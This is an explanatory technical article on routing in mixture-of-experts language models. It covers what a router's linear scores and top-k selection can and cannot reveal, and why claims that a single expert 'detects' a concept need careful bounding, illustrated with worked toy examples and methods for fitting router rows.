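# Expert routing in mixture-of-experts language models: what the router reads and what a single expert can be said to detect

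## How a router chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a text-generating neural network that contains many interchangeable sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of text. A small component called the router chooses which ones to run. This design lets a model store far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than it uses at any one moment. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) describes MoE as a standard architecture for large language models. The router's choices are discrete, and anyone who runs an open model can log them, so researchers have tried to read them as signs of what the model is processing. Some label a single expert as the detector of a topic, a tone or a concept.

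Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton, in which a gating network decides how much each of several small networks counts for a given input. All the small networks ran on every input, so adding experts added computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, avoided this by running only the few experts that the gating network scored highest, which allowed layers with thousands of experts and models of up to 137 billion parameters. The largest open-weight models of 2026 (those whose parameters anyone can download) have far more parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active.

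A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, and the running total is called the residual stream. In OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models, this vector is 2,880 numbers long (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

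An MoE layer keeps attention but replaces the single feed-forward network with a router and many smaller networks, called experts. In gpt-oss-120b, about 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters are in the MoE blocks. Each layer has 128 experts and runs 4 of them per token, so a token uses only about 3.6 billion of those parameters. Attention and the output vocabulary bring the total used per token to 5.1 billion.

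### One routing step

*Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) describes how gpt-oss-20b chooses experts. The model has 24 layers with 32 experts each and runs 4 experts per token. Let x be a token's residual stream just after attention.

1. Normalise the vector: h = RMSNorm(x). This divides x by the root mean square of its entries and then rescales each entry by a learned factor. The length of x drops out, so only its direction affects the routing.
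2. Score every expert: s = Wh + b. The matrix W has one row per expert, so expert i gets the score sᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ. The score sᵢ is the expert's router logit and wᵢ is its router row.
3. Select the k experts with the highest logits.
4. Turn the selected logits into gate weights with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where j runs over the selected experts only. All other experts have a gate weight of zero.
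5. Run each selected expert on h to get an output vector yᵢ.
6. Add up the outputs, each multiplied by its gate weight: y = Σ gᵢyᵢ.
7. Return x + y to the residual stream.

If a toy layer has four experts and k = 2, and the logits for some token are 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, the router selects experts 1 and 2. Expert 1 gets the gate weight exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.5)), about 0.62, and expert 2 gets the remaining 0.38. Expert 3's logit is only 0.1 below expert 2's, so a slight numerical disturbance could reverse their order, while expert 4's is 2.5 below. A log of selected experts doesn't show this difference between experts 3 and 4 because it includes neither.

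That loss of detail comes from top-k selection. A softmax over all the experts would blend them smoothly, but *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes top-k gating as a piecewise rule, in which the set of active experts stays fixed within a region of the input space and changes at the region's edge. Whether expert 2 is selected in the example also depends on the other experts' logits. With the same logit of 1.5, it would not have been selected if expert 3's logit had been 1.6.

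Each layer repeats the procedure with its own router and its own experts, so expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next. In gpt-oss-20b, a single layer can select any of 35,960 different sets of four experts. Nuriyev and Kulp recorded the selected sets at all 24 layers and trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from them. On passages of 32 tokens, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A single expert is much less informative than this full record. Experts in this model run on one token in eight on average, and knowing whether an expert with that rate ran on a given token provides about half a bit of information.

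Nobody assigns the experts their roles. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, warn against thinking of them as predefined modules such as "the code expert". Training adjusts the router together with the rest of the model, mainly to improve next-token prediction. Li points out that an expert gets no training signal from a token it did not process. Each router row is therefore shaped largely by tokens for which its expert was already in the top k, and by any pressure the developers add to spread tokens across experts.

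### Variants that change what a selection means

A single linear map remains the standard router in open-weight models, according to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026). Developers vary almost everything around it.

Routers differ in how they convert logits into gate weights. Some use a softmax, while others use a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which maps each expert's logit s to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other logits. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that with either function, a model may rescale the selected scores to sum to one or leave them unchanged. Both functions preserve the order of the logits, so the toy layer selects experts 1 and 2 with either one. Their gate weights are 0.45 and 0.28 with a softmax over all four experts and no rescaling, but 0.52 and 0.48 with rescaled sigmoids. A gate weight of 0.5 in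 two different models is therefore not evidence that the match is equally strong in both. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) uses a third function in its V4 models, the square root of ln(1 + exp(s)), which has no upper limit.

Load balancing matters more for interpretation, because it can change which experts are selected. Shazeer and colleagues found that their gating network kept selecting the same few experts. Those experts trained faster, and the network then selected them even more often. To counter this during training, they summed each expert's gate values over a batch of examples and penalised the squared coefficient of variation of those sums, which is large when a few experts dominate. ElKady and colleagues note that this penalty sends some tokens to experts that are not their best match.

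Many recent models balance the load by giving each expert a selection bias, a number separate from the b in the logit formula. Training raises this bias when the expert is underused and lowers it when the expert is overloaded. Kimi K3 has such a bias. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), an engineering paper on running that model, reports that the router adds the bias to each expert's sigmoid score, picks the 16 highest sums, and then computes the gate weights from the sigmoid scores without the bias. In the toy layer, the sigmoid scores are 0.88, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.27. A bias of 0.05 on expert 3 would put it ahead of expert 2, although the token's state matches expert 2 better, so a prediction from the router rows alone would be wrong for that token.

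Many models also have shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router. The routing log therefore omits them, along with anything they compute about a topic. Shared experts are meant to hold what all tokens need, so that the routed experts do not each have to learn it. Kimi K3 has two per layer, DeepSeek-V4 has one, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has none, according to Li.

Some layers have no learned router to interpret. The MoE models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) keep an ordinary feed-forward network in their first three layers. The first three MoE layers of DeepSeek-V4 assign experts by a fixed hash of the token's ID. These hash-routed layers send a given token to the same experts whatever the surrounding text, so any routing pattern in them can only reflect vocabulary.

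The meaning of "the residual stream" also varies between models. DeepSeek widened the stream in V4 to four parallel vectors, and each layer works on a weighted mix of them. Moonshot AI wrote on its Kimi site in July 2026 that K3 retrieves the outputs of earlier layers selectively instead of accumulating them uniformly. K3's router also computes its scores from a vector of 7,168 numbers, while the selected experts receive a projection of that vector with 3,584. The projection may lose a distinction that the router used to select an expert.

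The router sends each token to exactly k of the N routed experts in a layer, so the average expert runs on k/N of all tokens. This fraction is the base rate for any claim about a single expert.

| Model | Routed experts per layer (N) | Selected per token (k) | Average share of tokens per expert | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 3.1% | OpenAI |
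| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | *When Are Experts Misrouted?* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 2.3% | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1.6% | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | *GC-MoE K3* |

### Features, neurons and probes

In interpretability research, the study of what a model computes internally, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as being in French or standing inside a quotation. A neuron is one number inside a network, and it is monosemantic if it goes up in response to a single feature. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

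The usual explanation is superposition. A model can store more features than it has dimensions if it gives them directions that overlap a little. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three at 120 degrees to one another. Each has a dot product of −0.5 with each of the other two, so reading one feature picks up interference from the others. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

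Sparse routing may reduce the need for this sharing. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee compared neurons inside experts with neurons in ordinary feed-forward networks. They found that the expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and that the gap grew as routing became sparser. They suggest that sparsity also pushes whole experts toward being less polysemantic. The neuron comparison does not establish this, because an expert whose neurons each represent a single feature can still represent as many features as it has neurons.

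Researchers commonly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes to find features. An SAE is a second network trained on the language model's internal states. It rewrites each state as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, under a constraint that leaves most of the dictionary unused for any one token. Researchers then try to name a direction from the texts that activate it. A probe is a classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from the state. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

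A router row computes a weighted sum over the state, as a linear probe does. But the row is not trained on labels for French or anything else, and whether its expert is chosen depends on how the 31 or 895 other rows scored the same token, while a probe's result depends only on its own score.

### Four claims in "this expert detects X"

*Expert 114* is a study of one expert among the 256 in layer 14 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 40-layer model that runs 8 per token. It connects that expert with text in which a model speaks about its own processing from the inside, and it puts explicit bounds on the claim. Bounds are needed because the short sentence "this expert detects X" can mean any of four things:

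- The router selects the expert more often on X than on other text.
- X accounts for most of the expert's selections.
- The expert's router row reads X itself, and not something that accompanies X.
- The model uses the expert's output because of X.

Suppose French makes up 1% of the tokens in a collection of text, and the router selects a certain expert on 60% of the French tokens and 12% of the others. That fivefold preference would stand out in a chart of selection rates by language. Yet French supplies only about 5% of the expert's selections, because the other tokens are so much more numerous. Load balancing makes this normal for uncommon topics. In a model like gpt-oss-20b, where an average expert runs on one token in eight, the router could select an expert with an average load on every French token, and 92% of that expert's selections would still be on other tokens.

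Measurements on real models are consistent with this account. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied six open models using text from domains such as mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. They scored every neuron in every expert by how much it contributed on each domain, then identified the experts in which one domain's neurons were over-represented. On new text, the combined share of routing to those experts was 3.7 to 26.0 percentage points higher for their own domain than for the others. The same experts also contained neurons for other domains and continued to process text from them. Groups of experts, at least, therefore have domain preferences, but no expert is exclusive to one domain.

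Neither kind of count shows what the router row responds to. French text differs from English in its accented letters, short function words, tokenization, and probably its subject matter. A row that responds to any of these will select its expert more often on French. To show that the row responds to the French language itself, a researcher has to vary either the language or one of these features while holding the rest fixed, and see which change moves the logit.

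The fourth claim concerns what happens after selection. Zhou and colleagues calculate a neuron's contribution by multiplying the expert's gate weight, the neuron's activation, and the vector the neuron writes to the residual stream. Any of these can be small, so an expert can run on every French token and add almost nothing. It can also add something that later layers don't use, or that another expert would have added in its place. Testing whether the expert matters requires an intervention, such as silencing it and measuring how much worse the model predicts French. Even a clear loss does not justify the words "because of X", since the expert's role is not specific to French if silencing it damages German and Italian just as badly.

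## What theory says a linear router can respond to

A router's arithmetic limits what the choice of an expert can mean, and these limits can be derived without measuring a real model. Many of them arise because the router's rows compete for each token.

### Selection depends on the other experts

In a layer that runs one expert per token, the router picks expert i when sᵢ > sⱼ for every other expert j. In terms of the router rows, each comparison is (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h + (bᵢ − bⱼ) > 0, which holds in a half-space, the set of states on one side of a flat boundary. Expert i runs where all N − 1 of its half-spaces overlap. This region is always convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its states. Su, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, identify the resulting map as a power diagram, a relative of the map that assigns every point to its nearest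 centre. Without biases, the region is also a cone, so multiplying a state by a positive number doesn't change its expert, as Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) note in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*.

When k is above 1, the states routed to a particular set of k experts still occupy a convex region, because each expert in the set has to outscore every expert outside it. But each expert belongs to many sets, so the states that reach it fill a union of convex regions, which need not be convex. In gpt-oss-20b, each expert belongs to 4,495 of the 35,960 possible sets, so its region can combine up to 4,495 convex pieces. Su and colleagues illustrate this with three experts and k = 2. Expert 1 runs everywhere except in the wedge where both other experts outscore it, so its region is not convex.

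An even smaller example shows how this can affect a label. Suppose a layer has three experts and k = 2, a single number x describes the state, and the three logits are −0.5, x and −x.

| x | Logits of experts 1, 2 and 3 | Experts that run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5, 2, −2 | 1 and 2 |
| 0 | −0.5, 0, 0 | 2 and 3 |
| −2 | −0.5, −2, 2 | 1 and 3 |

Expert 1's logit never changes, but the expert runs whenever x is above 0.5 or below −0.5, because one of the other two logits has then dropped below −0.5. Suppose x measures how positive or negative a text is. Expert 1 would then run on praise and on abuse but not on neutral text, and a researcher reading the routing log might reasonably label it a detector of strong feeling. That label would predict the log perfectly, even though expert 1's row is all zeros and the pattern comes entirely from the rows of experts 2 and 3. A linear probe with one threshold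 on x could not reproduce the pattern, so top-k selection can track a property that no single row computes. The researcher could get some warning from expert 1's gate weight, which is only 0.08 at x = 2.

Running several experts together also makes it harder to work out what each one does from the layer's combined output. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) studies a statistical model in which each expert predicts a number and the data reveal only the mixture. If two experts that run together make similar predictions, changes in one can partly cancel changes in the other. When k experts run together, the paper's upper bound on the error in recovering the individual experts contains the factor Δ^−(2k−2), which grows as the smallest difference Δ between experts shrinks. Halving Δ multiplies this factor by 4 when k = 2 and by 64 when k = 4. When k = 1, the bound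 for the selected expert's function does not depend on Δ. The true difficulty may be smaller than these upper bounds suggest.

### A row has meaning only relative to the other rows

Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the top-k selection nor the softmax output. The logits keep their order, and the shift multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Adding the same vector v to every router row shifts the logits by v · h, which varies by token but is the same for every expert. The router therefore picks the same experts with the same gate weights, and no routing log could distinguish it from the original. Routing depends only on the differences wᵢ − wⱼ or, equivalently, on the centred rows (each row minus the average row).

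Suppose a layer's router has the rows (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1), and the first coordinate of the state measures how French the text is. The routing doesn't depend on that coordinate, because subtracting the average row, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1). A researcher who compared each row separately with the French direction would wrongly conclude that all three experts detect French, because every cosine similarity is at least 0.94.

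Routers that use a sigmoid are a partial exception. Shifting all the logits equally changes their sigmoid scores by different amounts, so the gate weights can change. If the model adds a selection bias after the sigmoid, as Kimi K3 does, the selection can change too. For example, with logits of 1.5 for expert 2 and 1.4 for expert 3, a bias of 0.02 on expert 3 puts it ahead, 0.822 to 0.818. If both logits fall by 1.5, expert 2 leads, 0.500 to 0.495, because the sigmoid is steeper near zero and the gap between the unbiased scores now exceeds the bias.

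### Similar states, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick base *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* on the observation that a linear map can increase the distance between two points only by a limited factor. In its simplest form, their first proposition bounds the distance between two tokens' logit vectors by ‖W‖ times the distance between their states, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. They refine the bound by splitting the difference between two states into a part along the directions in which the model's states vary most, and a remainder. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the remainder was negligible once the first part included 1,200 directions. The actual logit differences were far below both versions of the bound, so it limits their size but predicts them poorly.

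Similar logits can still select different experts when two logits are nearly tied. In the paper, when the researchers kept only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions in the states, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

The converse of the proposition also fails, because two states can differ greatly and still produce the same logits. The router of gpt-oss-20b turns 2,880 numbers into 32 logits, so at least 2,848 independent directions have no effect on any logit. The paper's abstract calls similarity of states both necessary and sufficient to explain similarity of expert usage, but "necessary" is too strong. Across five pre-trained models, sequences with similar average states used similar experts, but in some of the models, sequences with dissimilar average states used either similar or different ones.

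Still, the general claim that routing depends on the states is well supported. Pairs of texts from different datasets had less similar states than pairs from the same dataset, which accounts for the domain preferences that earlier studies reported. The researchers also changed the states by repeating each input up to 12 times. This strengthened a direction common to all the states, and expert usage on texts from different domains converged. *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, a companion paper by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, reports the same dependence at initialisation. A random linear router spreads tokens across experts if the tokens' states are diverse, but its routing collapses if the states collapse.

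The second proposition concerns load balancing. Write each state as μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and the ξ parts average to zero. If the router's rows wᵢ had different dot products with μ, every token would get the same push toward the same experts. The analysis uses a simplified balancing loss, the squared distance between the average softmax output and an even split. For small logits, this loss is approximately the sum of the squared deviations of the dot products wᵢ · μ from their mean, divided by the square of the number of experts. It is smallest when all rows have the same dot product with μ, so that (wᵢ − wⱼ) · μ = 0 for every pair of experts. That shared dot product can be large, so a raw row may resemble μ even though μ has no influence on routing.

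The derivation covers a router trained only for balance. Balancing is a minor part of a real model's training objective, so the researchers expect it to reduce the influence of shared directions but not eliminate it. Which directions are shared also depends on the batch. French distinguishes some tokens from others in a mixed batch, but when the whole batch is French it is part of μ, and balancing works against any expert that responds to it.

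In *Beyond Magnitude*, Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026) argue that standard routers still operate on states dominated by shared structure. Their router compares each token's state with a running average of the layer's states. Subtracting that average cut the number of dimensions holding half the variance from about 105 to about 20. With one expert per token and 182 million active parameters, their model averaged 42.23% on nine benchmarks, compared with 41.56% for a standard router.

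This gain is hard to attribute to the subtraction. In a linear router, subtracting a fixed average state from h only changes each expert's bias. Xiros and colleagues' router is not linear, and it also normalises its vectors and compresses them to 64 dimensions. Widening that bottleneck to 128 dimensions lowered the score to 40.96%, below the standard router's.

### Three obstacles to reading the experts

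The *Myth* paper accepts that routing follows the states, and then gives three observations against reading expert usage in human terms.

The best known experiment used solutions written by 60 reasoning models to 30 problems from the February 2025 HMMT mathematics competition. The researchers recorded which experts three MoE models used on each solution and found the smallest group of experts that handled 80% of the token visits. They measured the overlap between two groups as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either. Solutions by different models to the same problem overlapped by about 60%. Solutions by one model to different problems overlapped at least as much, and repeated solutions by one model to the same problem overlapped much more.

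The 60% overlap means little by itself, because two random groups that each contained three quarters of the experts would overlap that much. It is more informative that changing the author altered the routing about as much as changing the problem did. But every text was competition mathematics, so the test is no evidence against a preference for mathematics over, say, law. Authors also differ in wording and layout, and an expert that handled a particular kind of phrase or notation would respond to those differences.

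Expert usage on a prompt does not predict usage on the answer. The researchers gave the instruction-tuned model Ling-mini pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as the concept to explain or the language in which to solve a problem. The two prompts in each pair used nearly identical experts, but during the answers, usage stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. Logging only prompts can therefore miss a distinction that appears in the model's own text.

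Finally, unrelated prompts can use the same experts in late layers, as a question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon did in gpt-oss-20b. In the last two layers, the researchers kept only the 12 of 32 experts per layer that were most active on one hand-written paragraph. This raised the model's prediction loss on prompts about four topics by less than 10%, but did far more damage on generated answers. The researchers suspect that late layers already represent the coming output, and gpt-oss opens its answers in much the same way whatever the prompt. An ERNIE 4.5 model without that style of reasoning showed no comparable overlap, so the problem may be specific to certain models.

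### Does it follow that specialisation is a myth?

The argument that routing follows the geometry of the hidden states explains where specialisation comes from, but does not show that experts don't specialise. Every linear readout follows that geometry, including a probe that identifies French almost without error. If the states of French tokens lie apart from the rest, a router can separate them, and the expert that receives them specialises in French. The paper's own conclusion calls specialisation crucial to MoE performance and defends a narrower claim than the title, that router logits need not measure similarity the way people do.

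In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove that a linear router can respond to quite abstract content, in this case the task. Each task is a sentence pattern to be filled in with facts, such as a city and its country, or a language and a country where people speak it. They construct a one-layer transformer in which one attention head produces a vector that depends on the pattern and the position in it, and another produces a vector that depends on the subject. The pattern vectors are linearly independent, so a linear top-1 router can send each task to its own expert. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. In their experiments on synthetic data, experts matched tasks much more clearly when the training objective explicitly rewarded it.

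Herbst and colleagues offer a way to reconcile specialisation with the HMMT result. After automatically interpreting hundreds of experts, they concluded that experts handle fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than specialising in broad domains such as biology or simply processing particular tokens. Such experts would respond to how a solution is written, which can differ greatly between two models solving the same problem.

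The *Myth* paper also attributes specialisation to the representation space and not to the routing architecture, but training shapes the states to suit the router. In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) trained versions of a small GPT-2 model with eight experts per layer and compared their perplexity on the LAMBADA text benchmark (lower means better prediction). A learned router reached 19.3, a random projection frozen from the start reached 20.1, and a router that used eight coordinates of the state directly as its logits reached 18.9. Drawing new random logits on every pass gave 35.0, worse than the 31.6 of a model without experts.

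So the routing has to depend consistently on content, but the router need not learn anything. When Mohamud and colleagues examined the trained coordinate-based models, tokens bound for different experts were more clearly separated along the coordinates used for routing than along others, because the rest of the model had learned to separate them there. This matters for the claim that an expert's row reads a concept. A frozen random row is never trained, but its expert can receive a consistent kind of token because the rest of the model has learned to give those tokens states that score highly on that row.

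Many different routings can also work about equally well. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports 62 experiments on models of 76 to 84 million parameters. Five routers based on cosine similarity had perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72, statistically equivalent within a margin of one point. Perplexity was 1.1 to 2.2 points higher with several alternatives, including fixed random routing, while a standard linear router with 5.3 times as many routing parameters reached 32.76. At this scale, at least, good performance does not require a particular division of labour among experts, and a role found in one model may have no counterpart in another.

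### How a row comes to resemble its expert's inputs

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, explain more specifically how a router row gets its content. Their argument starts from the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. The logit of expert i is wᵢ · h, so the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a multiple of h. Inside the expert, each input neuron computes a dot product u · h with its own weight vector u, and the gradient with respect to u is another multiple of the same h. In their formulation, a token updates an expert's weights and row only if the expert ran on it. Over training, a row and its expert's input weights therefore both accumulate weighted sums of the same tokens' states, which they call geometric coupling.

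The shared history makes alignment likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the multipliers differ between the row and the neurons and may have opposite signs. AdamW, the usual optimiser, also rescales each coordinate separately. In models that apply the softmax to all experts without rescaling the selected weights, unselected rows also get updates through the softmax denominator.

Ahrac and colleagues looked for the coupling in three trained models by running them on 1,000 Wikipedia titles and measuring how strongly each expert's input neurons responded before any activation function. These neurons form two banks, called gate and up. In all three models, selected experts with higher router logits tended to respond more strongly. The difference in response between selected and unselected experts was less consistent. The table gives the average difference, in standardised units, and the number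 of layers in which it was positive.

| Model | Gate neurons | Up neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 (16 of 16 layers) | +0.292 (16 of 16) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.166 (48 of 48) | −0.014 (13 of 48) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 (22 of 40) | +0.281 (39 of 40) |

They also tested OLMoE one layer at a time by removing the part of each selected expert's input that lay along its router row, while keeping the selection and gate weights fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the model's loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median of 32 control directions, all perpendicular to the row. In the remaining layer the loss fell slightly. The row direction thus usually carries information that the expert uses, though it was the most damaging of the 33 directions to remove in only one layer. Because of shift invariance, whatever all the rows have in common doesn't affect routing, but a raw row still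 includes it. The controls, being perpendicular to the row, contain less of it, so some of the damage may come from losing a component that has nothing to do with the particular expert. Repeating the test with centred rows would settle this.

The same doubt applies to their finding about load balancing. They trained two models of about a billion parameters, one with an auxiliary balancing loss and one with selection biases only. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. They conclude that the balancing loss breaks the coupling and leaves the softmax with less expert-specific signal. But high similarity between raw rows does not show that routing has lost signal, because the rows (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.8, route exactly as (0, 1) and (0, −1) do, with a similarity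 of −1.

It is also unclear whether the balancing loss caused the similarity. That loss depends on the softmax probabilities, which do not change when all the logits rise by the same amount, so for any token its gradients sum to zero across the rows. Under plain gradient descent it therefore cannot move the average row, although it could under AdamW, which rescales the gradients. The model with the balancing loss also had a router z-loss, which penalises the square of ln Σ exp(sⱼ). This quantity does change when all the logits rise by the same amount, and penalising it pushes every row in a common direction. The z-loss is therefore a plausible cause, and the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the balancing loss.

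If rows mostly summarise the tokens that their experts have received, an explicit summary should be able to replace them. Ahrac and colleagues built a router that keeps a running average, called a centroid, of the states sent to each expert. It adds a balancing bias to each centroid's cosine similarity with the token, then picks the experts with the highest totals. Its training perplexity was 15.40, 2.6% higher than the 15.01 of a learned router with the same kind of bias. It also balanced load better, with the busiest expert 3.7% above average, compared with 8.4% for the learned router.

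The gap between the centroid router and the learned one was largest for rare words and for tokens near a boundary between experts, and it vanished for the most frequent words. Whatever learned rows contain beyond an average therefore seems to matter most for unusual tokens, which are the ones a detector of an uncommon concept would have to handle. The overall result is weaker evidence about learned rows than it looks, because a substitute can perform nearly as well without working in the same way. In a smaller model, the frozen random router of Mohamud and colleagues also came close to a learned one, but that doesn't show that learned rows are random.

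### Toy models of sparse routing and superposition

Chaudhari and colleagues ask whether sparse routing reduces superposition. Their models process lists of artificial features instead of language. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A router sends each list to one or more experts, each of which compresses it into a few dimensions and tries to reconstruct it. Because the features are known in advance, the researchers can see from an expert's weight matrix which features it stores and how much they interfere.

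Their main measure is the number of features stored per dimension, weighted by how much each expert is used. With 100 features and the same total number of parameters, an ordinary network with 20 dimensions had the most superposition. Splitting the dimensions among 4, 10 and then 20 experts progressively reduced it towards one feature per dimension. The ordinary network still reconstructed its input better, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The researchers attribute the reduced superposition to each feature competing for space only with other features sent to the same expert.

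These measurements describe the experts' weights, not the routing decisions. An expert can store a feature cleanly while the router sends most inputs containing that feature elsewhere. A further experiment used models with ten experts and k = 1. Of 1,000 experts from models with standard random initialisation, 461 stored no feature cleanly and 387 stored exactly one. On average, those 387 ran on 9.6% of all inputs, 17.9% of inputs where their feature appeared with others, and 67.2% of inputs where it appeared alone.

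The toy router also has an easier task than a language model's router, because it receives each feature on its own coordinate, whereas a language model's router receives a residual stream in which features already overlap. The result therefore cannot show that a router row would pick one concept out of that stream. It also does not test the separate hypothesis that specialisation is itself superposed, with one expert serving several unrelated concepts. Chaudhari and colleagues add that their idea of an expert occupying a feature's direction may not hold when k > 1, because the expert's region is then a union of cones.

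## Recovering router rows and residual-stream signatures

To find out whether an expert responds to French, a researcher needs the expert's router row and the residual-stream signature of French. The signature is the average state of French tokens minus the average state of a comparison group, such as English tokens. Both vectors have one entry per coordinate of the state, so their directions can be compared, but a row can detect French very well even if it points in a quite different direction from the signature.

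### Reading a row or fitting one

The simplest way to get a router row from an open model is to read it from the published weights. The other way is to run the model, record the router's input states and output logits, and fit the row that maps one to the other. This helps when the software doesn't expose the weights or stores them at reduced precision, and *Expert 114* obtained its expert's row this way. A recording is also easy to check against published weights, because the published row should reproduce the recorded logits almost exactly.

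For the fit, stack n recorded states of d numbers each into a matrix H with n rows and d columns, and put the expert's n logits into a vector s. Ridge regression chooses the row w that minimises

‖Hw − s‖² + λ‖w‖²,

and the solution is

ŵ = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀs.

The coefficient on an extra column of ones in H, exempt from the penalty, estimates the bias. The penalty λ keeps the calculation stable when the states hardly vary in some directions, but it also shrinks the estimate, most strongly in those directions. In most regression problems the penalty guards against noise, but here the logits are exact up to rounding, so a very small λ is enough. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the minimum-norm solution, which is the shortest row that fits the data.

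The fit assumes a linear router, which most open models have, and it needs the vector that the router multiplies. In gpt-oss-20b, that vector is the normalised state h. If a researcher records the residual stream x before normalisation, the logits are not a linear function of x, because the divisor RMS(x) varies from token to token. Using u = x / RMS(x) restores linearity, but the fit then returns a different row, because RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ. If w is the stored row and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, then w · (γ ⊙ u) = (γ ⊙ w) · u, so the fit returns γ ⊙ w. With a gain of (2, 1), for example, the stored row (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). Both rows give correct logits, w with h and γ ⊙ w with u, but it is a mistake to compare a stored row with a signature measured before the gain.

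Finally, the tokens have to be varied enough. Suppose states have three coordinates and the true row is (0.5, −1, 0.25), with no bias. A researcher records three states and computes the minimum-norm fit, which is (0.2, −1, 0.4).

| State | True logit | Logit from the fitted row |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0), not used in the fit | 0.5 | 0.2 |

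The fitted row reproduces every recorded logit but is not the true row. The third state is the sum of the first two, so it adds no information, and the data establish only that w₂ = −1 and w₁ + 2w₃ = 1. Any row that meets both conditions fits perfectly. The true row differs from the fitted one by 0.15 × (2, 0, −1), a vector whose dot product with every recorded state is zero.

More text of the same kind would not expose the error, because the third coordinate is twice the first in all the recorded states. The cosine similarity between the two rows is 0.96, too high to raise suspicion. A larger penalty doesn't help either. With λ = 1, the fit becomes (1/7, −4/7, 2/7), which has the same gap and no longer reproduces the recorded logits. Only a state whose third coordinate is not twice its first, such as (1, 0, 0), can reveal the error.

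In gpt-oss-20b, a complete fit needs at least 2,881 suitably independent tokens, one for each coordinate and one for the bias. In practice it needs many more, because ordinary text produces states that vary strongly in some directions and barely in others. A row fitted on English prose may predict almost perfectly on new English prose but fail on code, so a row fitted on a narrow set of prompts may be poor evidence of what the expert does elsewhere.

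### What logits, probabilities and selections determine

Raw logits determine each row and bias completely if the states are varied enough. Many recordings contain less than that. If a log holds softmax probabilities for all the experts, the logarithm of each probability equals the expert's logit minus a term that is the same for every expert. That term cancels in a difference:

ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h + (bᵢ − bⱼ).

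Least squares can recover these differences between router rows, but no amount of data can recover a vector added to every row. Fitting ln pᵢ directly as a linear function of h is a mistake, because the softmax's log normalizer, which cancels in log-probability differences, is not linear in h.

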